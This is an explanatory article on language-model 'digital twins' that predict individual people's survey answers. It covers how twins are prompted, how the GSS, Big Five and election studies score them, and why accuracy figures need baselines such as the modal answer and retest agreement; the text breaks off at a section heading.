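# Language-model digital twins: predicting how individual people answer survey and judgment questions

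## What a digital twin of a survey respondent is

A digital twin of a survey respondent is a large language model that has information about one real person and must answer new questions as that person would. The information can range from just age, gender, race and political leaning to a two-hour interview. Researchers put the same questions to the person and the twin and measure how often their answers agree. They also try to determine whether the answers agree because the model captured something specific to the person or because most people would have answered the same way, which is harder to establish.

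The name comes from engineering, where a digital twin is a computer model of one particular machine, such as a specific jet engine, that engineers keep updating with readings from that machine. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) object that the metaphor was extended to models of people without a rigorous conceptual analysis. The metaphor fits loosely, because survey respondents have no sensors supplying new readings. A respondent's twin is usually based on what the person reported over a few hours, and the language model fills in the rest from what it has learned about people in general.

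### How a twin arrives at an answer

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Its developers train it on a large body of writing, which sets the billions of internal numbers used in that calculation, and then train it further to follow instructions. A prompt is the text someone gives the model. If the prompt contains only a survey question and its answer options, the model will still pick an option, and tends to pick the same one every time. A model prompted this way, with no information about any person, is the generic model.

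Now add a sentence to the prompt: the respondent is a retired farmer in Nebraska who goes to church twice a week. Some options become likelier and others less likely. The added information is the conditioning, and it works entirely through the prompt. The internal numbers stay as they were, so one model can serve as the twin of a thousand different people, one prompt at a time. (Fine-tuning is the other route. It does change the internal numbers, by training the model further on answers that people have given.)

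Park, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins of 1,052 American adults with a prompt that is about as plain as they come. Filled in for an imaginary respondent, it looks roughly like this:

- Instruction: simulate one real survey respondent, and give the answers this person would give, going only by what the material lets you infer.
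- Information about the person: the transcript of an interview, in which the respondent talks about a childhood on a farm, a divorce, a job at a hospital and a long quarrel with a neighbor.
- Question: can most people be trusted, or can you not be too careful in dealing with people?
- Answer options: most people can be trusted; you can't be too careful; it depends.
- Format: repeat one of the options word for word.

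The researchers then compare the twin's choice with the real person's. The question they score this way is the target question, and its real answer has to stay out of the prompt, or the twin could copy it. When Park and colleagues gave twins survey answers to work from, they first removed the questions they were about to ask. For a personality test, they removed every question on the same trait.

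*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) instead gave the model a person's past survey answers and told it to stay consistent with them. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a more elaborate setup, with a twin for each of several thousand members of Pew's American survey panel. Each twin answered one question at a time, and Pew added each answer to the prompt so that later answers could agree with earlier ones. The twin got the questions in the same order as its human counterpart, and in Spanish if the person had taken the survey in Spanish. The prompt also included the person's demographics, voting record and 71 items on their political outlook from an earlier survey.

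Pew also had a second language model, acting as a social scientist, write down what each profile seemed to imply, and added those remarks to the prompt. One remark was that a young, college-educated city dweller who is online almost constantly probably comes across a wide range of news sources. The respondent never said this. It may well be true, but it is the model's assumption about such people, and it now appears in the profile alongside what the respondent did report.

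Removing personal information from a twin can show how much that information contributes. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to a model given a person's answers to over 500 earlier questions, a model given 14 demographic attributes, and a generic model given no information about the person. A twin based only on attributes such as age, gender, race and political ideology is a demographic twin. Any twin with more information should at least predict better than the demographic twin, and both should predict better than the generic model.

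### The usual tests

Much of this research scores twins on one of two questionnaires that social scientists were using long before language models existed.

The General Social Survey (GSS) has for decades asked representative samples of American adults about topics such as government spending, race relations and belief in God. It runs every two years and repeats a core set of questions each time. Most of these questions have a short list of fixed options, so a twin is easy to score by whether it picks the same option as the person. Park and colleagues scored their twins on 150 of the core questions.

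The Big Five inventory measures five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In the common version, respondents rate how well each of 44 short descriptions fits them on a five-point scale. A person's extraversion score is the average of eight ratings, including the one for "is talkative", with the scale flipped for descriptions like "is reserved" that indicate low extraversion. A twin can therefore get individual items wrong and still come close to the person's score, which is much harder to do on the GSS.

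Peng and colleagues worry that well-known surveys and experiments may overlap with the models' training text. This overlap would mostly help a model predict typical answers and which answers tend to go together. It could hardly help predict how one particular respondent answered a recent survey. So it matters a good deal whether a study reports success at predicting these general patterns or individual answers.

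### Matching the totals and matching the person

A sample of twins can succeed in two ways. It can match the population, meaning that if 60% of people choose an option, about 60% of twins choose it too. It can also match individuals, meaning that the twins who choose the option belong to the people who chose it. Either kind of match can occur without the other.

Suppose four people say whether their city should build a new library, and each person's twin gives the same answer as that person. Then someone shuffles the twins' answers among the four.

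| Person | Person's answer | Twin's answer | Twin's answer after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | Yes | No |
| Carol | No | No | Yes |
| Dan | No | No | No |
| Total "Yes" | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The total is still exactly right, so a pollster who looked only at the bottom row would see no difference between the last two columns. Of the two people whose shuffled twins answer Yes, one said Yes and one said No, and the same is true of the two whose twins answer No. Knowing a shuffled twin's answer therefore doesn't help predict its person's answer. Ana and Dan still match their twins, but coin flips would also match two of the four people on average.

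When most people give the same answer to a question, many matches between twins and people happen by chance. If 70% of a thousand people answer Yes, and their perfect twins are randomly shuffled among them, the twins' answers will still match about 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 for the Yes pairs plus 0.3 × 0.3 for the No pairs). Predicting Yes for everyone would be right 70% of the time, without a language model. The percentage of correct answers is therefore nearly meaningless unless we also know how accurate guessing would be.

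Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) make the argument from random reassignment in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* They also point out that predictions can be wrong on average and still rank people correctly. If people rate their trust in Congress from 0 to 10 and every twin's answer is two points too high, the average is badly wrong but the ordering is perfect. A researcher can ask a modest number of real people, estimate the two-point error and subtract it. This correction doesn't work for the shuffled twins, because it can't supply the information about individuals that their predictions lack.

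Pew Research Center says that asking a model directly for an overall percentage generally gives a more accurate estimate than building individual twins. It built twins anyway, partly because they allow any breakdown by party, age or race that a real survey would allow, with subgroups that add up properly, and partly because they make it possible to see where the model goes wrong. Some of its errors are large. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that 98% of the twins answered "China" when asked who gains more from trade between the United States and China, compared with 42% of American adults. Shuffling would make almost no difference on that question, because nearly every twin gave the same answer.

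### From silicon samples to digital twins

We date the field to 2023, when Argyle and colleagues published *Out of One, Many*. According to Wang and colleagues, Argyle's team gave a language model sociodemographic profiles and collected its answers as a sample, now called a silicon sample. The method, silicon sampling, uses these answers in place of human respondents' answers. It is naturally suited to estimating how a population would answer. Later studies found that the averages could look right while the spread of answers, or the pattern within subgroups, was wrong.

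In 2024 Park and colleagues turned to predicting individuals. An AI interviewer talked with each participant for about two hours, and the model received the whole transcript in its prompt. The study, first titled "Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People", became known for finding that the twins reproduced people's GSS answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own two weeks later, a figure repeated in Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025). That figure is a ratio, and the shuffling example suggests why it matters what a twin with no interview would have scored on it.

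Other researchers could not easily rerun the study because the interviews were private. In 2025, Toubia and colleagues addressed this by releasing Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that anyone can use to build twins. For it, 2,058 Americans each answered about 500 questions, some of them twice, but the dataset does not include interviews.

Peng and colleagues then invited the Twin-2K-500 respondents back for 19 new studies and found that twins given each person's full record were only slightly more accurate than the generic model. They first circulated the work in 2025, and *Science Advances* published it in 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which Pew Research Center released in September 2026, reports that the twins it tested estimated public opinion poorly, especially for Republicans and Black adults. Wang and colleagues reanalyzed Twin-2K-500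 and found twins that could reproduce average effects but gave little information about who departs from the average.

In the same year, Park and colleagues repeated their study with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and got a more hopeful result. Twins that had both the interview and the survey answers did clearly better on the GSS than demographic twins. The 2026 evidence is therefore mixed, partly because the twins had different information and different things to predict across studies.

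### What people want twins for

Toubia and colleagues envision pilot studies in which a researcher tries many versions of an experiment on twins and runs only the promising ones with human participants. They also expect firms to test product ideas on twins. Stanford HAI adds testing public health messages and predicting how people would respond to economic or political shocks. Peng and colleagues mention agents that would negotiate, work or date on a person's behalf.

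Three researchers from the interview study founded the simulation company Simile after collecting their data. A fourth holds equity in it, and a fifth co-founded a different simulation company. Simile has raised $100 million, according to Peng and colleagues. Simulated results have also appeared in the news. Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* reports that Axios presented figures from the simulation firm Aaru as the views of American adults, and later had to add a note explaining what Aaru does.

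These uses have different requirements. An opinion poll needs accurate totals, while a pilot study only needs the twins to react to the better message in the right direction. An agent that negotiates for someone needs that person's own preferences, and here even respectable accuracy can mislead. If the answers in the earlier example were shuffled only among people of the same age, gender, race and party, the overall totals would stay the same, and so would the totals for each of those groups. The twins would still beat chance, because groups differ in their opinions, but each twin would be giving the answers of someone else in its person's group. A good score for a digital twin therefore doesn't show how much the model can predict about the person beyond what it would predict for anyone similar.

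## Scoring a twin against the real person

To score a twin, researchers have to question the real person twice. They first ask participants the target questions and keep the answers out of the twins' prompts. About two weeks later, they ask the same people the same questions again. Then they compare each twin's answers with the real person's and calculate how well much simpler predictors would have done.

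The second round is needed because people don't always answer the same question the same way. In the study by Park and colleagues, participants repeated their own answers to the GSS questions 79.5% of the time. They were more consistent on questions with two options (88.4%) than on ordered scales (72.3%), where it is easy to switch between "agree" and "strongly agree". This retest agreement is the natural benchmark for a twin's accuracy.

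Either round could serve as the truth. Park and colleagues use the first. When they checked against the second, accuracy fell by about two points for twins that had both the interview and the survey answers, and by only a tenth of a point for demographic twins. The interview and survey answers came from the first round, so the richer twins probably picked up some of what was peculiar to that occasion, such as the person having a bad week. The ranking of the twins didn't change.

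### Four scores for the same answers

Suppose four people rate their trust in the city council from 1 to 5, and their twins do the same.

| Person | First answer | Answer two weeks later | Twin's answer | Twin's distance from first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Carol | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Dan | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Exact-match accuracy is the share of twins that pick the same option as their person. Only Ben's twin does, so accuracy here is 25%. Park and colleagues score the GSS this way. Exact matching suits a question about religion or marital status, where no wrong option is closer to the truth than another. It is harsh on a rating scale, because Carol's twin, which is one step off, gets no more credit than if it were three steps off.

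Peng and colleagues give partial credit for close answers. To calculate accuracy, they average the distances between the twins' answers and the people's (the mean absolute deviation), divide by the length of the scale, and subtract the result from 1. Here the average distance is (1 + 0 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 1 and the scale is 4 steps long, so accuracy is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

Normalized accuracy divides a twin's accuracy by the person's retest agreement. With exact matching, the twins' accuracy is 0.25 and three of the four people repeated their answer exactly, so normalized accuracy is 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33. With partial credit, the twins' accuracy is 0.75 and the people's second answers score 0.94 against their first, so normalized accuracy is 0.75 / 0.94 = 0.80.

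Across-person correlation measures whether people with higher answers also have twins with higher answers. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. The people's answers differ from their average of 3 by −2, −1, 1 and 2. The twins' answers differ from their average of 2.5 by −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying each person's difference by their twin's and adding the results gives 3. The squared differences add up to 10 for the people and 1 for the twins. Dividing 3 by √(10 × 1) = 3.16 gives a correlation of 0.95.

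Depending on the measure, these four twins are 25% accurate, 75% accurate, or almost perfectly correlated with their people. The level and spread of the answers don't affect the correlation, so it is high even though the twins use only 2 and 3 while the people use nearly the whole scale. If every twin gives the same answer, the correlation is undefined because the calculation divides by zero. Peng and colleagues enter 0 in such cases when they compare kinds of twins. Park and colleagues leave undefined correlations out of their averages, which penalizes a model less for often giving a constant answer.

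### What guessing would score

On the 150 GSS questions that Park and colleagues scored, picking options at random gets 35% right. Predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone (the modal-answer baseline) gets 59.3% right without any information about individuals.

The researchers computed that baseline from their participants' answers, but this gave it little unfair advantage over the twins. Anyone could have come close by looking up the most common answers in the public 2022 GSS. On the 132 questions where Park and colleagues could make the comparison, those answers were right 56.3% of the time, less than a percentage point below the sample's own most common answers. For a question that no survey has asked before, there is nothing to look up, and the generic model is the obvious substitute.

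Giving partial credit for close answers raises the score a twin can get by guessing. Random answers score 0.629 on the outcomes that Peng and colleagues studied. If people's answers were spread evenly along a scale, always choosing the midpoint would score 0.75, and more if the answers clustered in the middle. A twin can therefore score 0.75 without predicting how people differ.

The best single guess for everyone also depends on the measure. It is the most common answer when scoring exact matches, but the median when scoring distance, because the median minimizes the average distance to people's answers. Park and colleagues had participants play five economic games with real money, deciding how much to keep, give away or risk. Predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model fine-tuned on demographics alone missed by 0.25, less than any of the prompted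 twins, even though it gave every participant the same answer in each game. Researchers who used the average as their baseline could mistake the model's lower error for insight into individuals.

### Why normalized accuracy looks so high

For the GSS, the modal-answer baseline divided by retest agreement is 59.3 / 79.5, or about 0.75. Predicting the same answers for everyone is therefore "75% as accurate" as people are at repeating their own answers. Random guessing scores 0.44. A twin that beats the modal answer but not the retest scores between 0.75 and 1, so a large difference in what twins capture about individuals appears as a small difference in score.

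It is more informative to put the modal answer at 0 and the retest at 1:

rescaled score = (accuracy − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3)

| Predictor on the GSS | Accuracy | Normalized accuracy | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.44 | −1.20 |
| Modal answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0 |
| Imaginary twin | 70% | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 1 |

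Each percentage point of accuracy adds about 0.05 to the rescaled score, and a negative score means guessing the modal answer would have been more accurate.

The well-known 85% from the first interview study looks less impressive on the rescaled score. The 2026 paper by Park and colleagues includes interview twins from their first analysis, which ran on the older model GPT-4o. These twins have a normalized accuracy of 0.83 but a rescaled score of 0.31. Demographic twins running on GPT-4o had a normalized accuracy of 0.71, even though they did worse than the modal answer.

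Averaging can also distort the ratio. On the Big Five, the best twins' correlation with their people was 0.86 and the people's retest correlation was 0.95, a ratio of 0.91. Yet Park and colleagues list a normalized value of 1.00, probably because they divide person by person before averaging, so the very large ratios of a few very inconsistent people raise the average. Their main text now gives raw accuracy next to retest agreement and leaves the normalized values to the supplement.

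Economists use the same kind of rescaling to judge theories. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) places a model between a naive rule, such as guessing at random, and the smallest error that any rule could achieve with the same information. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) gives the formula:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − best error)

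On the GSS, the modal answer has an error rate of 40.7% and the retest 20.5%, so a twin with a 30% error rate scores (40.7 − 30) / (40.7 − 20.5) = 0.53, as in the table. This measure can make a model look better or worse than its accuracy does. Economic models usually fall well short of perfect accuracy, but *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* reports that several studies found them nearly complete, meaning that little more could be predicted from the available data.

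### Retest agreement is not a strict ceiling

The rescaled score differs from completeness because it puts retest agreement at the top of its scale instead of the best possible prediction.

A person who says yes with probability 0.9 each time, independently of earlier answers, will give the same answer on a retest 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). A twin that always says yes matches that person 90% of the time, and dividing 90% by 82% gives a normalized accuracy of 1.10. The score exceeds 1 because chance affects both answers in a retest, but only the person's answer when they are compared with a twin whose answer never changes.

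For yes/no questions, the gap between retest agreement and the best possible accuracy is widest, at 12.5 points, for people who say yes three times out of four. They repeat their answer 62.5% of the time, but always predicting yes is right 75% of the time. There is no gap for people who always give the same answer or who are equally likely to say yes or no. If everyone answered independently each time, the 88.4% retest agreement on the GSS's two-option questions would allow a best possible accuracy of up to about 94%.

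People may remember what they said two weeks ago, which raises retest agreement, or change their minds, which lowers it. Park and colleagues compared their retest correlations with published reliability estimates from GSS panels, which questioned the same people every two years. The two-week correlations were higher for 108 of 131 questions. The researchers take this to mean that few opinions changed and that memory, or answering online, may have helped people repeat themselves. If so, the retest is a demanding benchmark, though the data don't show whether memory raises agreement more than chance variation in both sets of answers lowers it. A rescaled score of 1 means that the twin predicts an answer as well as asking the person again would, and a better predictor could score higher.

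A twin can assign a probability to each option, which captures that someone would say yes nine times out of ten, as a single answer cannot. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between those probabilities and the outcome, which is 1 for the option the person chose and 0 for the others, so lower is better. A twin that gives yes a probability of 0.9 scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 if the person says yes, and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if the person says no. The Brier skill score is 0 if the probabilities do no better than always forecasting the sample's own split of answers, and 1 if they are perfect. Park and colleagues scored twins of 200 participants this way. Demographic twins had a skill score of 0.03, and twins with both interview and survey answers had a skill score of 0.28.

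### Correcting a correlation for noise

Inconsistency also weakens correlations. If Dan would have answered 4 on another day, even a twin that captured Dan's settled opinion wouldn't line up perfectly with the recorded 5. Spearman's correction estimates how strong the correlation would be without such noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of people's answers × reliability of twins' answers)

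Reliability here is the correlation between two rounds of the same answers. For the ordered GSS questions, Park and colleagues found a reliability of 0.76 for people. When they ran the twins a second time, the answers hardly changed, with a correlation of about 0.98. Twins with both interview and survey answers had an observed correlation of 0.64 with their people, and 0.64 / √(0.76 × 0.98) = 0.74. (These are latent correlations. They estimate how closely the underlying opinions are related, on the assumption that each set of answer options cuts a continuous opinion into steps, and they usually come out higher than ordinary correlations.)

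The twins' corrected correlation of 0.74 is well below its maximum of 1. The people's reliability of 0.76 is not the right comparison, because the correction has already removed the noise from the 0.74. The uncorrected correlation of 0.64 has a maximum of 0.87, the square root of that reliability (√0.76), because even a perfect twin would be scored against one round of noisy answers.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) applies the same rule to the average answers of whole societies. Its ceiling averages 0.90, which squares to 0.81, so about a fifth of the variance between societies in the survey was sampling noise.

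As Park and colleagues point out, accuracy has no such correction. The corrected correlation also concerns the person's answer with the noise removed, which nobody observes. It is the right figure for judging whether a twin captures stable opinions, but the uncorrected figure is more relevant for predicting what a respondent will tick next week.

### When accuracy and correlation part

Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate how much they feel a lack of control, from 1 to 7. One answers 2 and the other 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 and 3, while twins with each person's full record might answer 3 and 5. All four twins are off by one point, so both pairs have an accuracy of 1 − 1/6 = 0.83 and no exact matches. But only the full-record twins put the two people in the right order, because the demographic twins give the same answer for both.

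In one of their studies, switching from demographic twins to twins with the full record raised the across-person correlation for an outcome measuring lack of control from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. Anyone looking only at accuracy would have concluded that hundreds of extra answers per person barely helped.

When twins' answers are all one point too high, like the trust ratings in the earlier example, researchers can still correct them with a few human answers.

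The Big Five results of Park and colleagues show the same split. Interview twins and survey twins reproduced which of a person's five traits were high and which were low about equally well, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.82. But the interview twins had a larger average error on the five-point scale, 0.57 compared with 0.49 for the survey twins. They were further off on each person's overall level, and they exaggerated the differences between the person's traits.

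### Correlations within one person

Those correlations of 0.83 and 0.82 are averages of within-person correlations, each computed over five trait scores, rather than across-person correlations. Within-person correlations can be high even when the twins contain no information about individuals.

Suppose Ana and Ben each rate how well four descriptions fit them, from 1 to 5, and every twin in the study gives a typical person's ratings.

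| Description | Every twin | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is considerate | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Does a thorough job | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Can be careless | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Starts quarrels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Across the four descriptions, the twins' ratings correlate 0.80 with Ana's and 0.89 with Ben's. Nearly everyone rates themselves as more considerate than quarrelsome, so the typical profile fits nearly everyone. But the twins' ratings are identical, so the correlation across people cannot be computed for any description.

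The same problem arises when psychologists measure how well people judge one another. *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities* separates trait accuracy (telling who is more agreeable than whom) from profile accuracy (telling whether one person is more agreeable than extraverted). *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* explains that overall profile agreement can overstate how well a judge understands someone, because a judge who knows only what people are usually like will still score well.

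*Who Did I Swipe On?* corrects for this by subtracting the sample's average answer to each question from the person's answer, which leaves what is distinctive about the person. If we take the typical ratings in the table as the averages, Ana's distinctive profile is −1, +1, −1, +1, and the twins' profiles are all zeros. The adjustment lowers agreement substantially even for judges who know the person well. In *The impostor phenomenon in the eye of knowledgeable others*, mothers' agreement with their children's self-descriptions fell from 0.47 overall to 0.29 on what was distinctive, and friends' agreement fell from 0.41 to 0.23.

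The economic games of Park and colleagues show how much the choice of correlation can matter for twins. Interview twins had an average correlation of 0.48 across the five games within each person, but only 0.11 across people within each game. The figures for demographic twins were 0.56 and 0.04, so they did better than interview twins on the first measure and worse on the second. People typically hand over more money in some games than in others, and a twin that reproduces those typical amounts gets a decent within-person correlation no matter whom it represents. The participants' own retest correlation was also far higher within people (0.90) than across them (0.44), so each kind of correlation needs its own benchmark.

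Peng and colleagues cite this as one reason the correlations in the first interview study were much higher than their own, which they computed across people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) avoids the confusion by reporting both kinds of correlation under different names, and compares each with the results of 1,000 random simulations.

### The figures to report

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) follows Peng and colleagues in reporting accuracy, across-person correlation, and the standard deviation of the twins' answers divided by that of the people's answers. The last measure helps detect twins that are too similar to one another.

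A small average error can hide poor predictions for some people. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had several models read a person's Facebook posts and fill in a Big Five questionnaire as that person. They compared the results with the same models' answers without any posts and with values drawn from the general population. They also looked separately at people with low, intermediate and high trait scores. The models did better near the middle. At the extremes they often stayed close to central values, or did well at one end and badly at the other. A twin that always answers near the middle can have a small average error because most people score there.

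Any report on twins should give at least these figures, for the same people and the same questions, with margins of error:

- The number of people and target questions, and what the researchers removed from the prompts.
- Accuracy and its formula, next to the scores of random answers, the best constant answer, the generic model and a demographic twin.
- Retest agreement and the time between the two rounds.
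- The uncorrected across-person correlation, and the number of questions on which every twin gave the same answer. If there is a corrected correlation, the reliabilities behind it belong here too.
- The spread of the twins' answers relative to the people's.
- The error for people with unusual answers, separately from everyone else's.

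## Giving the model only demographics or a short self-description

The easiest twin to build uses only facts that almost any survey already records, such as age, gender, race and party, so nobody has to sit for an interview or answer hundreds of extra questions. Most silicon sampling works this way.

### From a survey record to a sampled answer

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced silicon sampling using GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2020. (The journal version of their paper came out in 2023.) For an imaginary respondent to a survey about the 2016 presidential election, the method goes roughly like this:

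1. Take one person's record, a row of codes for gender, age, race, party, church attendance and so on.
2. Turn the codes into a short backstory in the first person: I am a woman, I am 61 years old, I am white, I am a strong Republican, I go to church.
3. Add the beginning of a sentence that the answer would complete, such as "In 2016, I voted for".
4. Look up the probability the model gives to each candidate's name. If the Republican's is above 0.5, count a Republican vote. (For open questions, the model instead draws its words at random, with likelier words coming up more often.)
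5. Repeat this for every record in the survey and add up the answers.

The backstories come from a representative survey because the people who write on the internet, where much of the training text comes from, are not a representative sample of voters. Written as a formula:

share answering Yes = sum over all backstories of (share of the population with that backstory × probability of Yes given that backstory)

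Suppose 70% of people under 40 want a new library and 40% of older people do. If under-40s wrote 80% of the text a model was trained on, its unprompted answer might reflect 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 64% support. In a town where half the adults are under 40, the right figure is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 55%, and sampling backstories from the town's residents gives that result. But this corrects only the mix of people, so the total will still be wrong if the model is wrong about what older people want.

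### What matched in the first study

Argyle and colleagues tested the method on the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running series of voter surveys. Their backstories for the 2012 and 2016 elections had ten elements, including party, ideology, interest in politics and state of residence, while those for 2020 had eight.

GPT-3's overall vote shares were fairly close to the respondents'. It estimated Mitt Romney's share of the two-party vote in 2012 at 39.1%, compared with 40.4% among the respondents. For Donald Trump, it estimated 43.2% in 2016, compared with 47.7%, and 47.2% in 2020, compared with 41.2%. The 2020 election took place after GPT-3's training text ended, so the model could not have learned the result from it.

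The simulated votes also matched individuals' real votes 85% to 89% of the time, depending on the year. The backstory included the person's party, which may be why these rates look far better than any of the GSS results. Among strong partisans, 97% of votes matched in all three elections, but predicting that everyone votes for their own party would probably do about as well. That rule makes no prediction for independents who lean toward neither party, and among them 59%, 62% and 53% of votes matched. In 2020, the correlation between these independents' simulated and real votes was 0.02.

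High agreement was also easy to reach in groups whose members nearly all vote the same way. GPT-3 matched 97% of Black respondents' 2012 votes and 82% of white respondents'. Yet the correlation between predicted and actual votes was lower for Black respondents (0.71 against 0.87), which would make sense if GPT-3 got nearly all its matches by predicting that almost every Black respondent voted Democratic.

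In a test unrelated to election results, GPT-3 listed four words describing Democrats or Republicans, as real respondents had done, and 2,873 people judged the lists without knowing their origin. They thought people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They correctly guessed the writer's party for 52.8% of GPT-3's lists and 60.1% of the human lists, compared with 33% by chance. In another test that didn't involve election results, GPT-3 received eleven of a respondent's survey answers and predicted a twelfth. Answers that were associated in the human data were mostly associated in the simulated data to about the same degree.

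Argyle and colleagues made their claim only about groups. They wrote that their results did not imply the model could simulate a specific individual, and in the test with eleven answers they chose not to score individual matches.

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) summarizes later work that also found problems with the group-level claim. Bisbee and colleagues found in 2024 that synthetic answers varied too little, shifted with the wording of the prompt, and gave different regression coefficients from human answers. Boelaert and colleagues found in 2025 that models returned nearly the same distribution of answers whichever group they were told to imitate. So the close match in US elections was not a good guide to other topics.

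### Five attributes or one paragraph on the GSS

Park and colleagues tested individual prediction directly, using the people they had interviewed. Their demographic twins received a backstory in the style of Argyle and colleagues that gave the person's ideology, party, race, gender and age. They also built twins from a short paragraph in which participants described themselves as they might to a stranger, including their background, personality and demographics. One participant wrote about living in New York, loving nature and restaurants, and being close to family.

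Neither kind of twin did much better on the GSS than predicting the most common answer for everyone. The last column of the table is scaled so that this baseline scores 0 and people's own retest scores 1.

| Predictor | Information about the person | Learned from other participants' answers? | Accuracy | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal answer | None | Yes | 59.3% | 0 |
| Twin from self-description | One paragraph | No | 59.7% | 0.02 |
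| Demographic twin | Five attributes | No | 60.4% | 0.05 |
| Decision trees | Five attributes | Yes | 62.1% | 0.14 |
| Fine-tuned language model | Demographics | Yes | 62.2% | 0.14 |
| The same people two weeks later | | | 79.5% | 1 |

A paragraph in someone's own words was no more useful than five demographic attributes, probably because few people introducing themselves to a stranger mention the topics the GSS covers, such as government spending, sex before marriage and confidence in institutions. The self-descriptions did slightly better than demographics on the Big Five, where people's remarks about their own personality are more relevant. Even there, the average error was 0.63 on the five-point scale, against 0.65 both for demographic twins and for predicting the average person every time.

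The two trained predictors in the table suggest that the demographic twins were limited more by the five attributes than by the model. The twins ran on Claude Opus 5.5, which had to rely on what it had learned about conservatives or 60-year-olds in general. The decision trees and the fine-tuned model (an open model with 27 billion parameters) could learn from several hundred other participants how people with given attributes answered each target question. If demographics contained much more information than the twins were using, this training should have improved predictions substantially, but it added less than two percentage points. The two trained predictors also scored within 0.1 points of each other despite using very different methods, which suggests that both were close to the limit of what these attributes can predict.

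But better information made a large difference. The same open model reached 75.2% when Park and colleagues fine-tuned it with interviews and survey answers instead of demographics. So on the GSS, the main limit is the information the model has about each person.

The model still matters somewhat. The demographic twins beat the modal answer by only 1.1 points, 38% of the fine-tuned model's 2.9-point gain. A thousand participants is also a small sample for learning how attributes combine, such as what is distinctive about young Black conservatives. A much larger study might therefore get a little past 62%, which is 17 points below the retest.

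### Naming the country

In a European study, adding one fact to the backstory changed the aggregate results substantially but barely changed the accuracy of individual predictions. Wang simulated respondents to the European Social Survey, which asks people across Europe the same questions. The study covered 42 questions and 685 people from each of 30 countries. It used two small open models, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), both far weaker than the model Park and colleagues used. The main results below are for Qwen, which did better.

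For each question, Wang averaged the real and simulated answers in each country and correlated the two sets of 30 averages. A backstory with only gender, age and birth year gave a median correlation of −0.03, so it was no use for ranking the countries. Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52, and the name alone, with no other facts about the person, gave the same result. A full backstory of 20 variables, including education, income and politics, gave 0.44.

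Pooling all the questions into one calculation would have given 0.82 for that full backstory. Some questions run from 0 to 10 and others from 1 to 4, and a model that uses each scale correctly will produce high averages where the real ones are high. The pooled figure therefore mostly reflects differences between questions.

Within countries, the correlation between simulated and real answers was negligible, with a median of 0.028 at best. When Wang reran the simulation, 95% of the variation among simulated people from the same country turned out to be random differences between runs.

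Demographics contained some usable information here. An ordinary regression on age, gender, education, income and left-right position reached a correlation of 0.21 with people's answers within a country. That is weak, about 4% of the variance, and the regression had the advantage of learning from the real answers. But the language models missed most of this information. A small model can therefore limit accuracy more than the information it is given.

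Part of the failure came from the prompts. Most gave the answer scale as bare numbers, such as 1–5, without saying what each end meant. On the question of whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, low numbers stand for agreement, and the model ranked the countries largely in reverse order, with a correlation of −0.82. It reversed the order on 11 of the 42 questions, and 10 of those had scales that ran opposite to the direction of the question. In a follow-up on 22 questions, Wang labeled the ends of the scale in words, which removed most of the problem. The median within-country correlation also rose, from 0.010 to 0.079, but stayed well below the regression's.

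#### What happens with the wrong country

Wang also replaced the country name in every respondent's backstory with a wrong one and left the rest unchanged. On questions whose scales ran in the expected direction, the median correlation with the respondents' real countries was 0.56 with the right name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a wrong one. The simulated differences between countries therefore did not come only from their different mixes of people.

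But the answers did not become more like those of the country named either. Scoring them against that country instead gave almost the same correlation. The rest of the backstory still partly revealed the real country, because details such as education categories differ across Europe. A simple classifier could identify the country from a backstory without its name 29% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing.

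Wang concludes that the name leads the model to make a country-level assumption, which details about the respondent do little to change. The results fit this conclusion, but the experiment can't show whether the model learned the assumption from real survey findings about Finland or just from what people tend to write about Finns.

#### A simpler forecast

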